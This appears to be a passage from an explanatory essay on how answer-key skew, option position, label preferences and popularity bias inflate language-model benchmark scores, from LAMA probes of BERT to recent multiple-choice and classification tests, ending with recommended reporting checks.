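Cao and colleagues base their conclusion partly on BERT-large's low score on the balanced WIKI-UNI dataset. They also put ten example facts before each question, which raised the model's LAMA score from 30.36% to 36.23%. But among candidates of the right type, the correct answer moved up in the ranking for 33% of the questions and down for 31%, so the examples mostly taught the model what type of word to give.

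Putting a relevant paragraph before the question raised BERT's score from 34.83% to 64.13% when the paragraph contained the answer, and lowered it from 25.37% to 23.26% when it didn't. BERT was evidently better at finding an answer in a text than at recalling one.

*BERT-kNN* (2020) is similarly sceptical. Adding a component that searches Wikipedia raised BERT-base's LAMA score by about 10 points. BERT had seen Wikipedia in training but couldn't recall what the search found there, so the paper concludes that BERT's knowledge is "mainly based on guessing". But failing to recall some facts doesn't show that BERT guessed the others.

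Xu and colleagues point to the scores that remain after they subtract the prompt's preference. Their results for BERT-large can be compared with Cao and colleagues', because both groups used LAMA's manual prompts on WIKI-UNI:

| Test | BERT-large on WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, any word allowed | 16.47% |
| Xu and colleagues, only labels of the right type allowed | 22.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, after the correction | 26.1% |

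Nearly two thirds of the difference between the first and last figures appears before any correction, so the difference probably comes mostly from the list of allowed answers. The two groups agree that prompt bias distorts the scores but disagree about how to interpret what remains after correcting for it. Xu and colleagues also tested a larger model, Llama 2 7B, which reached 31.9% on WIKI-UNI after the correction.

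Their conclusions are compatible if taken literally. Cao and colleagues say that the masked models of the time were not reliable, while Xu and colleagues say that language models could become good enough with more parameters and better prompts. A score of 31.9% shows that Llama 2 had useful information about the subjects, but a database with two out of three entries wrong would be useless. The newer models tested by Gekhman and colleagues did no better on questions chosen to be hard to guess, averaging 21.2% correct when they chose the most probable word at each step. None of these results covers the much larger models of 2026.

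Accuracy is also not enough to make a database reliable. Before relying on a single answer, a user would need to know whether it is a guess, and neither Cao and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested whether a model can identify its own guesses.

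## The same weakness in multiple-choice and yes/no tests

Many current tests offer a short list of answers instead of a gap to fill. In a multiple-choice test, the label is the letter of an option, such as A or D. A preference for D can't reflect something a model has learned about the world, as a preference for "Paris" may, but it still raises the model's score if D is the correct option more often than expected by chance.

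Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, collected the 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal court judges. The correct option is A for 28.9% of them, B and C for 24.8% each, and D for 21.5%, so a model that always answers A scores 28.9%.

Ovcharov then showed models the options without the question. To estimate the score a model could get just from preferring certain letters, Ovcharov calculated the chance term from Cohen's kappa, which is the score expected from giving the model's mix of letters at random. The figures below cover 8,128 of the questions, and the differences come from unrounded scores.

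| Model | Share of "A" answers | Score without the question | Expected from its letter preferences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Nova Pro | 17% | 23.2% | 24.6% | −1.4 |

Llama answered A almost every time, and always answering A scores 29.0% on these questions. Llama's 29.2% is above the 25% expected by chance, but that doesn't show that the model found clues in the options.

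### Moving the correct option

A stricter test varies the answer key instead of correcting for it. Ovcharov made four versions of each of 400 questions, placing the correct option first, second, third and last. The models again saw only the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last position 45.0% of the time and the first 7.7%. Its accuracy was 65.0% when the correct option came last and 12.2% when it came first.

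Averaging over the four positions removes anything such a habit can gain. If a model ignores what the options say, it picks position $j$ with some fixed probability $q_j$, and that is also its accuracy when the correct option is there. It has to pick one of the four, so

$$\frac{q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4}{4} = \frac{1}{4},$$

however strongly it prefers one of them. An average clearly above 25% must therefore come from the content of the options.

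| Model | Gap between best and worst position | Average over positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 points | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 points | 35.7% |
| Nova Pro | 18.0 points | 27.1% |

Nova Pro's average is too close to 25% to distinguish from chance. Sonnet has by far the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position, but it also uses the options' content. GPT-5.6 has hardly any such tendency and benefits most from the options.

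The average removes what a model gains from a habit, but the habit can still lower its score. A model that recognised every correct option but always answered D would average 25%. Sonnet's 35.7% may therefore understate how much it can tell from the options. The wide range in its accuracy applies only when the question is hidden. When Sonnet saw the question, with the options in their original order, it got 73.8% of the same 400 items right, and its preference for the last position probably matters much less there.

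Earlier researchers traced such habits to the letters, because a model may assign some letters a higher probability than others as an answer. Ovcharov tested this by replacing the Latin letters with Cyrillic ones or digits. Sonnet still picked the first option only 9% to 10% of the time, so its avoidance of that option depends mainly on position. Its preference for the last option varied with the labels, and it picked that option from 31.0% of the time with digits to 47.7% with Cyrillic letters.

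### Clues that remain after shuffling

Shuffling the options doesn't help if the correct one is recognisable by its wording. One question in the Ukrainian exam is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from the civil code, so a model that has learned the code can choose it without seeing the question.

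One remedy is to delete questions that a model can answer from the options alone, but this can leave questions that another model can answer that way. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options in eight random orders and deleted the question if Haiku chose correctly at least five times. This left the 8,128 questions in the first table. Given only the options for these, Haiku scored 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%. LAMA-UHN may have the same limitation, because its builders used BERT's associations to decide which names were too helpful.

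The exam has been public since July 2024, so newer models might have memorised it. Ovcharov checked this by hiding one wrong option and asking models to reproduce it, since its wording can't be derived from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact words in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. But when the question was removed, neither model did better on the items whose wrong options it could reproduce, so memorisation probably doesn't explain their scores.

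Replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions lowered Sonnet's score from 38.6% to 16.8% when it wasn't shown the question. Ovcharov considers the new version just as exploitable, because one could rule out the option the model chooses. That seems too harsh, since someone who did this and picked one of the other three at random would score 27.7%, barely better than the 25% expected by chance.

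The four-option questions in LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, avoid this problem. Each question lists several statements, and the options are combinations such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the question. Given only the options, Sonnet and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing.

### How often answers change, and where they go

A common way to measure a model's position habit is to count how often it chooses each letter. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), by Ok, Park and Lee, shows that this measure mixes two things. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once in every position. The flip rate $F$ is the share of questions on which the model doesn't choose the same option every time. The positional skew measures how unevenly its answers to those questions are spread across the letters.

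If a model sticks to one option, right or wrong, it chooses every letter once as the options rotate. Such questions can't make the letter counts uneven, so any unevenness comes from the questions that flip. With $f$ as the letter shares over all answers and $g$ as the shares over flipping questions only,

$$\text{std}(f) = F \cdot \text{std}(g),$$

where std is the standard deviation across letters. Two invented models show why the product can mislead:

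| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 20% | 80% |
| Letters chosen on those questions (A, B, C, D) | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 43.75%, 18.75%, 18.75%, 18.75% |
| Letters chosen on all questions | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% |

The letter counts are identical, but the order of the options affects four times as many of Y's answers.

The distinction also matters for corrections. Ok and colleagues tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks. Dividing each letter's probability by the model's general preference for that letter mainly reduced the skew and removed almost no flips. Asking each question in one order and its reverse, then combining the probabilities, removed about a third of the flips. Both methods roughly halved the variation in accuracy between positions of the correct option. Fewer flips don't always mean more correct answers, because combining the two orders sometimes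 made a model consistently choose a wrong option.

The more accurate a model is, the fewer questions it can flip on. Each question where the model flips produces at least one wrong answer among its $K$ rotations, so a model with accuracy $A$ over all rotations can flip on at most a fraction $K(1-A)$ of the questions. For a model that is 95% accurate with four options, that is 20%.

### When the favoured position is the wrong one

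Favouring one answer position doesn't always raise a model's score, because that position may not be correct more often than the others. EgoSchema asks five-option questions about long videos. In the 500 questions that *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) used, A is correct for 20.2% and E for 23.4%. The study had one model generate several answers and a second model, the verifier, rewatch the video and pick one. The weakest verifier, Phi-3.5-Vision, picked A up to 8 percentage points more often than A was correct. It picked E only 13.4% of the time, so it must have missed at least 50 of the 117 questions whose answer was E.

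An answer key with a disproportionate share of As would have hidden some of this weakness. The stronger verifiers didn't overuse A on EgoSchema, but across the study even the best models tended to avoid the last option. Sonnet favoured the last option on the Ukrainian exam, so a model's favourite position may differ from test to test.

Phi showed a significant bias toward the first option only when it replied with a bare letter, not when it used the requested "Answer: X" form.

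Some test designers balance the positions of the correct answers from the start. In *CARTE*, Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) spread them evenly over five positions in a test of knowledge about French regions, so always giving the same letter scores about 20%. Two small French models, Claire-7B and CroissantLLM, averaged 21.4% and 20.6%, which is no better than that. One of the five options is always "I don't know", which never counts as correct. A test-taker who reads the options can rule it out and guess among the other four, which raises the expected score to 25%.

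### A preference for famous names

Models can also favour an option for what it names, wherever it stands. Abdallah and colleagues tested this by keeping each question and its correct answer and changing how well known the wrong options were. These are the accuracies of two models on 874 questions that require combining several facts:

| Wrong options | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
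| All less popular than the right answer | 67.3% | 64.6% |
| Drawn at random | 65.1% | 62.8% |
| All more popular than the right answer | 58.7% | 55.4% |

These models scored about nine points lower when the wrong options were famous than when they were obscure. The comparison is fair because the questions and correct answers are the same in every row.

The evidence for the 22 smaller open models is weaker. Four of them, including Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, scored 0.2 to 2.6 points higher on these questions when all the wrong options were more popular than the right answer than when all were less popular. With the more popular wrong options, any mistake would count as a preference for popular answers, because the test offered no less popular wrong option. This limits the finding, stressed by Abdallah and colleagues, that open models that made a mistake on this version almost always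 chose something more popular than the right answer.

In another version, the correct answer was always "None of the above". The open models chose it only 11% of the time and chose the most popular name 34% of the time. That leaves about 27% for each of the two obscure names, so the models' tendency to favour the popular name was modest compared with their tendency to avoid "None of the above". DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, chose "None of the above" on 68.6% of the 874 questions, but scored only 31.2% with ordinary options. Its high score isn't evidence of knowledge, because a model that always chose "None of the above" would score 100%.

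### Right or wrong?

When a test has only two labels and one is correct much more often, a model can score very well by always giving that label. BIG-Bench Mistake tests whether models notice errors in step-by-step reasoning. Each question shows a problem, the steps so far and one new step, and the model judges whether the new step is correct. Most of the new steps are correct, so a model that always answers "correct" will be right most of the time.

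Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, gave Qwen3.5-27B between 128 and 1,024 judged examples in the prompt, depending on the task. Always answering "correct" beats it on arithmetic and nearly equals it on Dyck languages, a task about matching brackets:

| Task | Always "correct" | Qwen3.5-27B | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced accuracy |
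|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages | 94.7% | 95.1% | 100.0% | 7.0% | 53.5% |
| Word sorting | 84.3% | 90.5% | 98.9% | 45.6% | 72.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 80.5% | 76.7% | 82.4% | 53.4% | 67.9% |
| Object tracking | 77.5% | 84.85% | 97.8% | 40.4% | 69.07% |
| Logical deduction | 69.2% | 93.3% | 98.9% | 80.8% | 89.9% |

On object tracking, Qwen's accuracy is 84.85%, but its balanced accuracy is 69.07% because it caught only 42 of the 104 wrong steps.

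Other models did give the same answer every time. On word sorting, Llama 3.1 8B accepted every step and scored 84.3%, while Qwen3.5-9B rejected every step and scored 15.7%. Neither distinguished right steps from wrong ones, so both had a balanced accuracy of 50%. Skewed examples in the prompt, which can push a model towards the more common label, don't explain Qwen3.5-9B's rejections, since 82% of its examples were correct steps.

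Mo and colleagues also gave a separate prediction model Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations of the same object-tracking examples, along with simpler text features. That model rejected 93 of the 104 wrong steps and accepted 95.8% of the correct ones. The examples evidently contained useful information that Qwen did not use when it answered directly.

### Company promises, system logs and unsafe requests

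Skewed answer keys also occur in tests with more than two labels. JF-ICR tests how well models judge the commitments Japanese companies make when answering investors' questions. The labels run from −2 (a strong refusal) to +2 (a firm promise). In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that 139 of the test's 253 answers are labelled +1, so always answering "+1" scores 54.9%.

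| | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "+1" | 54.9% | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 235B | 54.2% | 0.36 |

By accuracy, three of the four models are indistinguishable from a program that never reads the answers. Macro F1, which counts every label equally, shows that they do use the text. With a more lenient score that also accepts neighbouring labels, always answering "+1" would be right for 240 of the 253 answers, or 94.9%. (Chang and colleagues put this at 91%, which doesn't match their own counts.)

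The wording of the instructions also affected how often models gave the majority label. When Chang and colleagues told the models to judge what a company's answer meant in practice instead of reading it literally, the models changed their label for 27.5% of the answers whose correct label was +1, most often from +1 to 0. When +1 is the majority label, instructions that encourage it can raise accuracy even if the models understand the answers no better.

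Balancing the answer key isn't always enough, because some measures still favour one label. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, tested whether models can spot faults in computer logs, using equal numbers of faulty and normal cases. Always answering "anomaly" gives 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.67 on that label. The two main models averaged 0.64 and 0.56. If these are F1 scores for the anomaly label, as the paper's discussion suggests, both did worse than the constant answer. Patel and colleagues therefore also report how often each model answers "anomaly". In their tests, two of the corrections for label preferences, contextual and batch calibration, didn't reliably balance the answers better.

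Models that judge whether requests are safe have a related weakness. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 such judges new definitions of "unsafe" and found that they mostly kept applying their own. Their verdicts still depend on the request, unlike a constant answer, but this behaviour can inflate scores in a similar way. A judge that ignores the stated rules will look accurate on any test whose rules happen to match its own.

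The same judges did use explanations of unfamiliar terms, which raised their F1 by an average of 0.06 on requests containing recent slang or events. Irrelevant explanations made little difference. The judges' prior assumptions therefore seem to matter most on subjects where those assumptions are already strong.

### Two older tests and their replacements

The first VQA dataset, from 2015, tested whether models could answer questions about images. Goyal and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of its questions beginning "What sport is", and that answering "yes" was correct for 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". They built a second version that pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both, so it can get at most one right.

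WNLI, part of the 2018 GLUE collection of language tests, requires models to work out what a pronoun refers to. Always giving the majority answer scored 65.1%. When Devlin and colleagues introduced BERT that year, they noted that every trained system submitted so far had done worse, so they submitted the majority answer for every question. GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, replaced WNLI with a differently worded version of the task, but the majority answer still scored about 65%. Mo and colleagues still included 71 WNLI questions in their 2026 evaluation.

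### Four things to publish with a score

The easiest check is to publish the answer distribution, which doesn't require running a model. Chang and colleagues recommend reporting it with the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. For JF-ICR, those two figures are enough to show that an accuracy of 55% means little.

The best constant answer should be scored with the same measure as the models. On the log test, the answer distribution looks harmless, and the problem is visible only in the F1 score for always answering "anomaly". For multiple-choice tests, Ok and colleagues recommend reporting the flip rate and positional skew alongside accuracy. This requires asking each question several times, but it shows when a model's answers depend on the order of the options, even if the correct answers are spread evenly across positions.

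Results by label show how a model handles the less common answers. Someone who wants to catch mistakes learns more from knowing that a model accepted 97.8% of correct steps and rejected 40.4% of wrong ones than from a single score of 84.85% or 69.07%. But each label needs enough questions for its result to be reliable. JF-ICR has only two answers labelled −2, so a model can score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them.

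The last check is to run each model without the question. Ovcharov recommends publishing this score for every model after subtracting the score its position habit would produce. A high result shows how much of the test the model could pass without seeing the questions, but doesn't prove that it ignores them when they are included. Testers need to repeat the check for each new model, since GPT-5.6 could answer half the questions from options that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 no help.
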